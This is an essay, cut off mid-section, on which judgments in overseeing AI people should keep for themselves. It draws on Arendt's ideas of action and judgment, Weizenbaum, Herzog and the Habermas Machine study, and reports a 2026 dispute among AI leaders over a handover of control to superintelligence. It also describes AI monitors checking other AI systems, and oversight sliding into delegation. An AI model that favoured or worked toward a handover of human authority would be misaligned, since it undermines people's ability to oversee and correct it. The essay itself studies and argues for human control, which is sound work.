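# Which Judgments in Overseeing AI Should People Never Delegate? An Account from Arendt's Idea of Political Action

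## What does it mean to hand a judgment over to AI?

AI oversight means setting limits for artificial intelligence systems, checking whether the systems stay within those limits, and correcting them when they do not. A company that builds a chatbot does this when it decides what the chatbot may help with, tests it before release, and retrains or withdraws it after a failure. Governments do it through laws and inspections. Governments and companies also use AI systems to run their own affairs, for example to rank job applicants, pick out tax returns for audit, or estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. People can leave more or less of the deciding to AI, whether they are overseeing it or using it to run their affairs.

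Deciding whether to hand a judgment over to an AI system is fairly easy when the system makes more mistakes than a person would, and harder when it makes fewer. Some people think certain decisions should stay with human beings even then. One source for that view is Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born political theorist who saw politics as something people do together, by speaking, acting and judging among equals. A reserved judgment is a decision that a rule or principle keeps for people. For instance, many legal systems let only a court send someone to prison, however good anyone else's advice might be.

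### Assistance and delegation

People delegate a judgment to an AI system when they let the system settle the question. If the system supplies facts, drafts or advice and a person still examines and settles the question, the system is only assisting. Delegation can be formal, as when an agency's rules let software approve a claim that nobody reads. It can also happen without a change in the rules, when the person who signs the decisions stops examining them.

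Imagine an officer in a benefits agency who decides whether to stop payments to people suspected of fraud. The agency buys a system that gives each file a risk score from 0 to 100. In the first month, the officer handles twenty files a day, reads each one, phones the claimant if something is unclear, and treats the score as one more fact. One woman's file has a score of 85 because her income doubled in March. The officer looks at her payslips, sees that her employer paid two months' wages at once, and closes the case.

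The high scores turn out to be right most of the time, so the officer starts spending less time on those files. The manager notices the faster pace and raises the target to sixty files a day. The officer has to write an explanation to depart from a high score but can follow one with a click. A year later the officer opens a high-scoring file, looks at the number and stops the payment. If the same woman's employer pays her late again, she loses her benefits, even though the payslips in her file show what happened. The law still names the officer as the decision-maker. Nobody at the agency decided to hand the decisions to a machine, and the manager could sincerely say that a person makes every one of them.

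Asking what could have changed the officer's decision helps to tell assistance from delegation in a case like this. In the first month, a fact in the file could have changed it, but after a year only a different score could.

The officer who stops the woman's payment despite the payslips in her file shows automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Accepting an obviously forged document because the score was low would be automation bias too. Automation bias is a kind of mistake, but delegation need not involve one. An officer who never reads the file has delegated the decision even if the score happens to be right. The agency in this example is imaginary, so we would need experiments to learn how often real officials and judges drift in this way.

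### People checking AI, and AI checking AI

AI oversight comes in two forms. In one, people check the system themselves. They test it before release, read samples of its output, look through records of what it did, and decide whether to change it or switch it off. This works as long as people have the time and knowledge to follow what the system is doing.

Both are running short in places. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. A company in that position has a lot of code to check and an obvious reason to have AI do some of the checking too.

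In the other form of oversight, one AI system checks another. A monitoring system might read each step a coding system takes and raise an alarm for people to review when a step looks dangerous. This is still assistance as long as somebody examines what the monitor reports and, from time to time, what it doesn't flag. If people accept the monitor's verdict without checking it, the company has delegated part of its oversight. Assistance can turn into delegation just as it did in the benefits agency, with the monitor's alarm in place of the risk score. The stakes are different, because a mistake in oversight can leave a faulty system running and making further mistakes.

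### What can go missing

Handing over a decision can do harm in two ways, and a system's accuracy does not rule out either of them.

A decision may lose its legitimacy, which is the decision-maker's right to decide for others. A judge has this right because a constitution and an appointment give it to her, and a bystander does not acquire it by knowing the law better than she does. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe that the right exists. The two can differ, since people may distrust a court that has every right to rule or willingly obey someone who has none. A survey of how people feel about machine decisions therefore measures only perceived legitimacy. If the woman in the example asks who decided to stop her money, and by what right, the answer after a year is that a score determined this and no law gave the score that power.

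Handing over a judgment may also stop people from finding and correcting errors. To correct a wrong decision, someone has to notice it, contest it and get it reversed. The woman will notice that her money has stopped, but to contest the decision she needs to know the reasons for it, and an officer who knows only that the score was high cannot give her any. To get it reversed, she needs an appeal officer who will read the payslips. If the appeal officer also goes by the score, the decision will stand and the agency will never learn that its system misreads late wages.

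The two losses need different remedies. A better system or a second, truly independent check might restore error correction, but neither would obviously restore legitimacy, because the right to decide does not come from being correct.

### Weizenbaum's argument of 1976

Half a century ago, Joseph Weizenbaum, a prominent computer scientist, argued that computers should not make some decisions, however capable they become. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen and later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There, in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program was simple, and he was disturbed that users thought it was intelligent.

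In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct, but he held that people should not give them such tasks. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), that computers reach their decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also cited Arendt's complaint about policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

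Weizenbaum wrote in his book that he could see no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours across a certain range of human affairs. Readers have often taken the book's argument for a claim about what machines cannot do. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, read it that way in a review, and Weizenbaum (1976) corrected him in *A Response to John McCarthy*.

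Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed most sharply over psychotherapy by machine. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what was lost in the process. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much harm to the wider culture. This was a prediction, which he offered as a belief that others might understand and still reject.

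His case against giving computers such decisions has two arguments of different strength. A longer extract in Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, ends with the conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet has a way of making computers wise. As the word "now" implies, this argument would lapse if someone built a wise computer. The other argument, about unacceptable bases, would survive, but it needs a further reason, since it is not obvious why the basis of a decision should matter when the decision is right.

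Weizenbaum had given part of such a reason four years earlier, in a 1972 text that Berry also quotes. He warned that when no human is responsible for a computer's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it. This worry concerns both error correction and legitimacy, since nobody has to answer for the decision. It applies less to present systems in one respect, because a modern chatbot will readily give reasons that a person can dispute. But it is harder to establish whether those reasons actually led to the decision, and giving them does not make anyone responsible for it.

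### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about a much bigger version of the same question, whether humanity should one day let superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intellect) take charge.

Many people in the industry already expected AI to take charge. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that there was a "silent consensus" to this effect. He said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company who expected a benevolent machine to rule permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better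 than everyone dying.

"We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November. An Anthropic employee had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes more of Wang's post. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant people losing all control over the future.

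Neither man named a company, but three days later Mills (2026) named Anthropic in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios. Mills reported that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions for them. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no numbers, so the report is decent evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this view, but weak evidence of how many do. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

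Mills attributes to Amodei and others the argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Supporters say, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei spoke of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in which "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans would make worse decisions, which comes close to describing a reserved judgment.

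Amodei answered the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went beyond slogans, at least in writing, by proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

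Amodei defends his position by distinguishing AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. He called the first "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover. Amodei said his view was "mixed" on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, since automation could save many lives. According to Castro's (2026) summary in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared government by AI to the old argument over autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

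Some critics did not believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers can reasonably infer such support from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address the February remark. The remark and the denial are consistent if "life-critical cases" means tasks like driving, and the phrase is vague enough to allow that reading.

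Many decisions fall on both sides of the distinction, which is a bigger difficulty. Stopping a woman's benefits is a task that software can complete from start to finish, but it is also an exercise of state power over a citizen. An agency that automates such tasks one by one may end up with a machine doing much of its governing without anyone having chosen that. Overseeing AI raises the same problem. Writing software is one of Amodei's examples of a task, but the software may be the next version of Claude, and he made an exception for that case. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", and that "we may want limits" on AI that creates new versions of itself, but he did not say where those limits should be.

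## What did Arendt mean by action, plurality and judgment?

Amodei's distinction between governing a society and completing a task resembles one that Hannah Arendt drew in *The Human Condition* (1958). She thought politics is a different kind of activity from making things or keeping people alive, and that philosophers since Plato had confused them. She had automation partly in mind, though she worried about it because a society that lived for its jobs would lose them. She believed that political questions need the agreement of many people and that no theorist can answer them alone, so she did not list decisions that people must keep for themselves. But her concepts describe what people do when they decide something together, and so what they might lose by handing the decision over.

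Imagine a nine-member town council that has to decide whether to close the local hospital. The hospital loses money every year. Its maternity ward handled 290 births last year, and the nearest other hospital is fifty minutes away by road.

### Labour, work and action

Arendt divides human activity into three kinds. Labour keeps people alive, and it never ends because they use up what it produces and need more. Work makes lasting things, such as tools and buildings. Action is what people begin together by word and deed, and it is the only one of the three that takes place between people without things as intermediaries.

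In Arendt's terms, the hospital's cooks labour, since everyone they feed will be hungry again tomorrow. The builders who put up the maternity wing did work, and the wing has outlasted them. When residents fill the town hall, argue about the closure and persuade two councillors to change their votes, they act. Labour, work and action are kinds of activity, not classes of people, so a nurse who washes patients in the morning and speaks at the meeting in the evening both labours and acts.

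Action depends on plurality, which means people are equal enough to understand each other and different enough to need speech. The residents have enough in common to follow each other's arguments about the hospital, but they differ enough that the council can't learn what everyone thinks by asking one of them, so it needs the meeting.

When people speak and act, they also show who they are, which Arendt distinguishes from what they are. Suppose a retired midwife comes to the meeting. Her age, profession and address are part of what she is, and she has each of them in common with other people. These facts lead everyone to expect her to defend the maternity ward. Instead she says that the ward handles too few difficult births to be safe, that she kept quiet about this for years, and that she would close the ward. The others learn something about her that no list of her qualities contained.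 Arendt thought that speakers cannot choose what they reveal about who they are, and that they usually see it less clearly than their listeners do. This is one reason she thought acting in public takes courage.

Natality is Arendt's term for the human capacity to begin something new. She connects it with birth because each newcomer is someone who has never existed before. Until now the council has had two options, to close the hospital or to keep paying for it. After the midwife sits down, a bus driver suggests that the town turn the building into a clinic and share an ambulance and a team of midwives with three nearby villages. Nobody could have predicted this suggestion from what they knew about the bus driver.

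But a suggestion only starts an action. Arendt points out that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one for setting something in motion and one for carrying it through. One person can begin an action, but others have to join in to finish it, so the bus driver needs support from the villages and the midwives, and five votes on the council.

### Unpredictable and irreversible

*Truth, politics, and democracy* opens with a passage from an interview in which Arendt says of action, "What comes of it we never know." Her claim leaves room for useful forecasts. The council can commission a good estimate of how many patients will make the fifty-minute journey, and Arendt accepted that statistical laws hold for large numbers. She wrote in *The Human Condition* that an electronic computer could foretell the future if the only difficulty were working out the consequences of an act.

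Other people respond to an action with actions of their own. If a council closes a hospital, the nurses may open a practice, leave the region or stand for election, and each of these would start something else. Arendt thought the full meaning of an action is clear only to someone who tells its story after it has ended.

Her claim is more convincing for some consequences than for others. Thousands of patients choosing between two hospitals will probably behave quite regularly, so a statistical model may predict their choices well. What one angry nurse will start is much harder to predict, and it may matter more to the town.

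The council cannot undo its decision either. It can reopen the building, but by then the surgeon has moved away and a man has died in an ambulance. Arendt believed that the remedy for this irreversibility is forgiving, and the remedy for unpredictability is promising.

To forgive people, in her sense, is to release them from the consequences of something they did without knowing what would follow. Without forgiveness, she argued, people could never escape the consequences of a single deed. She credited Jesus of Nazareth with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and thought the discovery's religious setting was no reason for secular readers to ignore it. Forgiveness does not apply to deliberate evil. Punishment is an alternative to forgiveness, since both try to end what the deed began, whereas revenge keeps it going.

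If voters can forgive councillors who misjudged the ambulance journey, the councillors can admit their mistake and try something else. Councillors who expect no forgiveness have a reason to defend the closure whatever happens. Forgiveness differs from error correction because it reverses nothing, but it can make people more willing to say that a decision was wrong.

Promises make the future somewhat more reliable. The council might promise to keep an ambulance in the town for ten years, and the villages to pay a third of the cost. Arendt compares promises to islands of security in an ocean of uncertainty, and warns that they lose their force when people try to secure the whole future with them. Forgiveness and promising both depend on plurality, because people cannot forgive themselves or be bound by promises they make only to themselves.

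### Why politics is not a way of making things

People who cannot predict one another might prefer to put somebody in control. Arendt traces this wish back to Plato, who described the ideal ruler as a craftsman. A carpenter pictures a bed before he makes it, chooses the wood, and can destroy the bed if he dislikes it. In Plato's *Republic*, the philosopher knows what the city should look like and shapes it to match. Arendt objects that this separates knowing from doing, so that a few people know what to do and give orders while the rest carry them out.

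Suppose a planner's ideal map of the region's hospitals leaves out the town's hospital. To the planner, the residents' objections are like knots in wood, which make the job harder but have no bearing on what the finished product should be. Arendt also thought that people who see politics as making will end up accepting any means that works, since an end's purpose is to justify the means. A maker can undo a mistake only by destroying the product, because forgiving and promising require people who can answer back.

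Some of the council's business is making. A budget has to add up, and a clinic needs a sound roof. The boundary between making and action has also moved over time. In Arendt's account, the ancient Greeks regarded lawmaking as a craft, so a city could hire a foreigner to write its laws, as it might hire one to build its walls. The Romans treated the founding of their city and its laws as the greatest political act. Arendt's distinction therefore does not settle whether the council could let an outsider write the rules under which it decides.

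Arendt objected to one-person rulers, even when they ruled well, because they shut citizens out of public affairs and told them to mind their own business. The trouble with such governments, she wrote, is often not cruelty "but rather that they work too well". She gives the example of Peisistratus, a tyrant of Athens whose rule people in antiquity compared to a golden age. Another tyrant, Periander of Corinth, made what she calls the only attempt in antiquity to abolish slavery.

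So even if the planner ran the region's hospitals better than nine councillors ever could, the residents would still have lost their part in deciding how to live together. Amodei's comparison between government by AI and efficient autocracy follows the same reasoning. Arendt also predicted that tyrannies inevitably lose their power, even if only in the distant future. She offers little evidence there for this historical claim, but the argument about losing a part in public affairs does not need it.

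### Power, and rule by nobody

Arendt uses "power" to mean what people have when they act together, and she says that it disappears when they part. Nobody can own or store it. What looks like a ruler's own power comes from what many other people do. She developed the idea in *On Violence* (1970) and argued there that power and violence are opposites, since a government relies on force when it is losing people's support.

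The council has the power to close the hospital as long as the staff hand in their keys, the ambulance drivers take the new route and the residents keep paying their taxes. If the staff keep coming to work and the residents bring them food, the council can still send in the police. Sending them in might empty the building, but it will not create a health service that anyone is willing to run.

Now suppose the council never discusses the matter. The regional health authority has a rule that it closes any maternity ward with fewer than 300 births a year. A clerk enters 290 for the town's ward, and the authority sends out a closure letter. The residents complain to the clerk, who points to the rule. The authority explains that the committee that wrote the rule years ago has since dissolved. Roadworks cut the town off for two months last year, so about forty women had to give birth elsewhere,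 but the residents have nobody to tell who could change the decision.

Arendt called bureaucracy the rule of nobody and warned that it can become one of the cruellest and most tyrannical kinds of rule, because, as she wrote in *On Violence*, there is no one left to answer for what is happening. The health authority may have had the legal right to adopt its rule. But because nobody has to answer for the closure, nobody has the job of finding out that the figure of 290 is misleading.

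This description leaves out that impersonal rules can prevent favouritism. A threshold that applies to every ward stops a councillor from saving the one where his daughter works. Arendt's complaint is fair when nobody has the authority to reconsider the rule or make an exception, but much less fair when someone does.

### Judging without a rule

The clerk who compares 290 with 300 is making a simple kind of judgment. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant called it determinant judgment, which means placing a particular case under a rule one already has. In reflective judgment, one has no ready rule and must start from the case itself.

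Arendt took up this distinction in her *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy*, published in 1982, seven years after her death. Zerilli (2005), in *We feel our freedom*, recounts her example of a rose. People decide that a rose is beautiful by looking at the flower in front of them, not by reasoning that all roses are beautiful and that this flower is a rose. In the same way, the council can look up whether the ward reaches the threshold, but not whether this town should keep paying for this hospital.

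Arendt draws her theory of political judgment from a theory of beauty. In both kinds of judgment, people expect others to agree but have no proof that could make them, as when someone calls a rose beautiful. Both also require some distance from one's own concerns. In "The Crisis in Culture", an essay in *Between Past and Future* (1961), Arendt says of works of art that people can see a thing as it appears only if they can forget their own cares and interests. In politics, a councillor whose firm hopes to buy the hospital's land will find it difficult to set that interest aside.

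Arendt was also interested in judgment without rules for a historical reason. In 1953 she wrote of the "ruin of our categories of thought and standards of judgment", a phrase that *A Capacity for Agreement* quotes and explains. The rise of totalitarian governments exposed this ruin but did not cause it, since custom and religion had begun losing their authority long before. People who can no longer rely on inherited standards have to judge without them.

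### How to form an opinion

In her 1967 essay *Truth and Politics*, Arendt says that a person forms an opinion by considering how a matter looks from the positions of people who are absent. Following Kant, she calls the ability to do this an enlarged mentality.

Suppose one of the councillors owns a car and lives near the town hall. She considers the closure from the positions of a pregnant woman in an outlying village who has no car, a shopkeeper whose taxes help cover the hospital's losses, and a nurse who would have to move away. She asks how the closure would look to her in each position. Arendt calls this "being and thinking in my own identity where actually I am not". The councillor does not try to feel what these people feel or adopt their views; the shopkeeper, for instance, may want the hospital to close because he has misread the accounts. The more positions she considers, and the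 better she imagines them, the more valid her opinion will be.

The councillor cannot reach her opinion by deduction. A proof about triangles holds no matter how many people reject it, and Arendt thought that all truth is coercive in this way and leaves no room for debate. If someone could prove that the hospital should close, the councillor would have no reason to think about the shopkeeper or the nurse.

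People still need to get the facts right to form sound opinions. Arendt tells a story about Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister at the end of the First World War. When asked whom future historians would blame for the war, he replied that he did not know, but that they would certainly not say that Belgium had invaded Germany. The council can likewise disagree about whether fifty minutes is too long to travel, but not about whether the journey takes fifty minutes.

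Adding up people's answers does not produce an opinion in Arendt's sense either. A survey might find that 60% of residents want to keep the hospital, and the council should know this. But each of those residents may have thought only about their own family. If the councillors simply adopted the majority's answer, the decision might be made without anyone in the town having considered the closure from more than one position. The council will still decide by vote, after its members have formed their opinions.

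Arendt believed that people can think in this way even when completely alone, and several of her readers have objected. According to Zerilli, Iris Marion Young argued that people can take account of others' perspectives because they have heard them, and that imagining oneself in someone else's place hides differences of power. The councillor might think hard about the woman in the village and still not know that the last bus leaves at six. Lisa Disch and Ronald Beiner also insisted on real dialogue.

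Zerilli answers that imagination does more than substitute for missing voices. It lets people look at a question from many positions while remaining partly outside all of them, including their own. She adds that Arendt never dismissed real conversation. Arendt's lecture notes, quoted in Amor Mundi's *The Courage of Judgment* (2013), support her by describing human beings as "needing each other's company even for thinking". Both sides have a point in the council's case. The councillor needs to hear from the village to learn about the bus, but she must then weigh what she hears against everything else. And she can only imagine the position of children who will be born there ten years from now.

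### Habermas's objection

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought this account of judgment lacked a foundation. Arendt denied that political judgments are claims to truth, and in his view this left "a yawning abyss between knowledge and opinion" that no argument could close. If one councillor thinks the closure is right and another thinks it is wrong, neither seems able to show that the other is mistaken. They can try to persuade each other, but it is unclear what would make one side's reasons better.

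Zerilli replies that Habermas has misunderstood Arendt's aim. He wanted a way to establish which judgments are valid, whereas she was mainly concerned with human freedom. Facts and knowledge claims may enter into a political judgment, but they do not amount to one, just as someone can know everything about how a flower reproduces without having decided whether it is beautiful.

Zerilli's main example is the Declaration of Sentiments of 1848, in which Elizabeth Cady Stanton and other campaigners declared that men and women are created equal. She points out that the established concept of political equality had applied to white men with property, so the signers could not extend it to women by logic alone. They had to see a connection between women and political equality that the concept did not contain, and ask others to see it too.

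This describes well how political ideas change, but it does not fully answer Habermas. Many people would say that opponents of women's equality were wrong, not just unimaginative, and that arguments helped to show this.

Arendt's own essay offers a better but incomplete reply. A councillor who gets the travel time wrong or forgets the villages has a worse opinion as a result. Other people can point out both faults by argument, so the abyss is narrower than Habermas suggests. But two councillors might know all the facts, consider every position and still disagree, and Arendt gives no further test of which one is right. Others may then be unable to show that the council's final answer is an error, and it is hard to say what it would mean for any adviser, human or machine, to answer the question better than the council.

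### Does the actor judge, or the spectator?

Readers also disagree about who does the judging. Kant was enthusiastic about the French Revolution as an onlooker, though he believed it would have been wrong to take part. Arendt made much of this in her lectures. In her view, people who act see only their own part of an event and have a stake in its outcome, while spectators can see the whole. She even said that critics and spectators, not actors, constitute the public realm. Longo and Kudina (2026) quote this passage with approval in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*.

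Beiner, who edited the lectures, concluded that Arendt had changed her mind about who judges. In her earlier essays judgment belongs to citizens who have to decide what to do, and in the lectures it belongs to spectators who look back. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, likewise treats actors and spectators as originally different people. If this is right, the nine councillors act, and the people in the public gallery judge them, followed by the local newspaper and eventually historians.

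But in the passage about critics and spectators, Arendt adds that "this critic and spectator sits in every actor". Zerilli therefore takes the spectator to be a way of relating to the world that anyone can adopt. Herzog (2021) agrees in *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, observing that people who act by day can think at night about what they did. This reading fits better with *Truth and Politics*, where Arendt describes a person still pondering an issue. For example, a councillor who has a week between the public meeting and the vote can step back and consider the whole question before voting.

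The disagreement affects whether people can let someone else make a decision and still keep their own judgment. They could if only spectators judge, since they could evaluate the decision afterwards. But if those who act also judge, people who only review decisions have already given up part of their judging.

### Is a hospital a political matter?

Using a hospital to explain Arendt's idea of politics raises a difficulty. She complained about what she called the rise of the social, meaning that housekeeping had moved out of the home and taken over public life. She wrote in *The Human Condition* that no activity that served only to keep people alive could enter politics in the Greek city-state. Hospitals keep people alive, and a health budget is housekeeping on a large scale. Taken strictly, her distinction would make the closure a job for administrators and leave the council with nothing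 political to decide.

Many critics read her this way. Denayer (2018), in *Hannah Arendt and the link between Public 'Truth' and Virtue*, reports their charge that she removed social and economic issues from politics and left politics an empty concept, though he believes they misread her. Ohly cites Habermas and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin for the related objection that Arendt's kind of freedom has no connection with the needs of people with vulnerable bodies. If the critics are right, her ideas are little help with decisions on benefits, housing or medical care, which are among the decisions people most want to be able to contest.

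Ohly responds by dividing such decisions into parts, and uses taxation as his example. Members of parliament act, in Arendt's sense, when they argue and vote about how to distribute tax money, but the officials who then distribute it are not acting. By the same reasoning, the council acts when it decides whether to close the hospital, while the staff who move the beds are carrying out a task.

This resolves the problem for the council's decision, but the distinction is hard to maintain for officials lower down. On Ohly's account, the benefits officer who noticed that an employer had paid two months' wages at once was only distributing money. Yet she had to judge a case that the score did not fit.

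Other readers of Arendt do not divide activities into separate spheres. Herzog, who goes on to apply Arendt's concepts to algorithms, draws on two of these readers, Seyla Benhabib and Patchen Markell. Benhabib treats judgment as part of moral life in general, not only of politics. Markell argues that people can begin something new in any sphere, as long as they recognise an event as a new point of departure. Herzog finds the same possibility wherever colleagues, neighbours or parents at a school meet as equals, and admits that this view may be more hopeful than Arendt's own.

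Passages in *The Human Condition* support this reading. Arendt writes that all human activities contain an element of action, and that most action and speech is about practical interests in the world. She also praises the labour movement, which fought over wages and conditions, because its members spoke and acted in public as human beings and not merely as holders of jobs. These passages are hard to reconcile with a ban on welfare and work as political subjects, though her remarks about the Greeks sometimes suggest one. On this reading, the midwife and the bus driver were also acting when they talked about births and ambulances.

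## Can an AI system take part in political judgment?

If people can act and judge together wherever they meet as equals, software can displace them in many places besides parliaments. Lisa Herzog worries about this in *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, where she finds that decisions by algorithm conflict with each of Arendt's concepts of plurality, natality and judgment. She thinks these conflicts would remain even if engineers removed every bias from the software.

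### Herzog's argument

Book lovers who meet in a shop might argue about a bestseller, recommend novels to each other and start a book club. An online shop also recommends books, but by comparing a customer's age, location and past purchases with those of other customers. In Arendt's terms, it deals with what the customers are and never with who they are. Herzog doubts that more data would change this, since it would only allow the shop to sort people into finer categories.

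Plurality also requires people to be visible to each other. A company that screens job applicants with software may keep its criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their answers. Human recruiters can be secretive too, but an applicant can at least confront a recruiter and demand an explanation.

Algorithms conflict with natality because they project past patterns into the future. If graduates of one university did well at a company, its software will favour the next graduates from there, and if the company used to turn women away, the software may go on doing so. Herzog allows that software can recombine existing elements, as IBM's Watson could when it combined flavours into new recipes. But Watson could not have noticed that a host's dinner guests were in no mood for experiments, and that the host should order pizza and talk through their relationship problems.

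The host who orders pizza also shows judgment, because she changes the purpose of the evening. Recipe software works in one domain, towards an end somebody else has set. Herzog concludes that algorithms may find new means but cannot find new ends. She adds that trying to convince an algorithm makes no sense. Anyone who wants a different result can only guess which inputs would produce it, which she thinks is worse than dealing with a rule-bound bureaucrat.

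Herzog doesn't want to ban algorithms, but she fears that organisations will use them for unsuitable decisions. She also fears that algorithms will gradually crowd out occasions for people to judge together, since each new system looks harmless on its own. For example, the staff of a benefits office might meet every morning to share out cases. If software allocates the cases instead, the staff save half an hour, but they lose an occasion on which one of them might have said that the office was pursuing the wrong goal. Herzog expects such losses to fall on junior staff and people who depend on public services, not on executives.

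### Three questions for sorting decisions

Herzog draws a question from each of Arendt's concepts to help people tell which decisions suit an algorithm:

- Is it appropriate to treat people according to categories fixed in advance, or does the decision have to take account of what is distinctive about them?
- Is it right to continue existing patterns, or might the situation need a new approach?
- Are the goal and the standard of success already clear, within a single domain, or are they open to debate?

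Chess suits a machine on all three counts, but social work does not, because a social worker and a client often have to find out together what the help is for. Herzog's example of a new approach is the treatment of drug addiction. People had seen addiction as a purely medical problem until political struggles drew attention to its social causes. Judged by her questions, it would probably be acceptable for software in the town with the loss-making hospital to choose the fastest route for an ambulance, but not to decide whether to close the maternity ward.

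She calls these considerations *pro tanto* reasons, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed. In an emergency, speed may matter more. An official with discretion may also use it for private gain, and then a rigid algorithm might be better. Her questions therefore don't show that any decision must always be left to people. She would often prefer a diverse group that talks face to face over either the algorithm or the lone official.

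Herzog's 2021 article describes the software of that time as rule-based and confined to narrow domains. She asked whether algorithms might one day match human judgment but considered this a distant prospect. Language models have since changed much of what she described, so each of her contrasts needs testing again.

### Can a machine speak for many people?

A councillor can now ask a chatbot how the hospital's closure would look to each group of residents and get plausible answers within seconds. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether such systems can help people who disagree. The researchers built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had objected to Arendt's account of judgment, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

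Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked a set of revised statements.

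To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. The writer earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. In other groups, the researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points after the machine's mediation, but did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to their numbers. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

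The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

This is good evidence that a machine can find wording that people with different opinions will accept. It is weaker evidence that the machine is better at this than people, because the human mediators were amateurs and the comparison left out the round of criticism. Opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that human mediators won, so much of the benefit may come from the procedure. The participants also never spoke to each other. The retired midwife could have sent the machine a paragraph about the maternity ward's safety, but nobody would have seen who she was or how hard it was for her to say it.

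The machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), describe its statements in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and do not treat the machine as a member of the group. They point out that a statement combining 1,000 opinions is already hard to check, since the system might have invented some of them. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that participants can inspect. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the result had real consequences.

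Some people may not take part, and a group statement can't include their opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Another objection concerns the aim of the deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, whereas the Habermas Machine searches for the statement that group members are most likely to endorse.

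### When AI systems stand in for people

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further and built a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions and ranks proposals in the user's name. The user can correct any of this afterwards.

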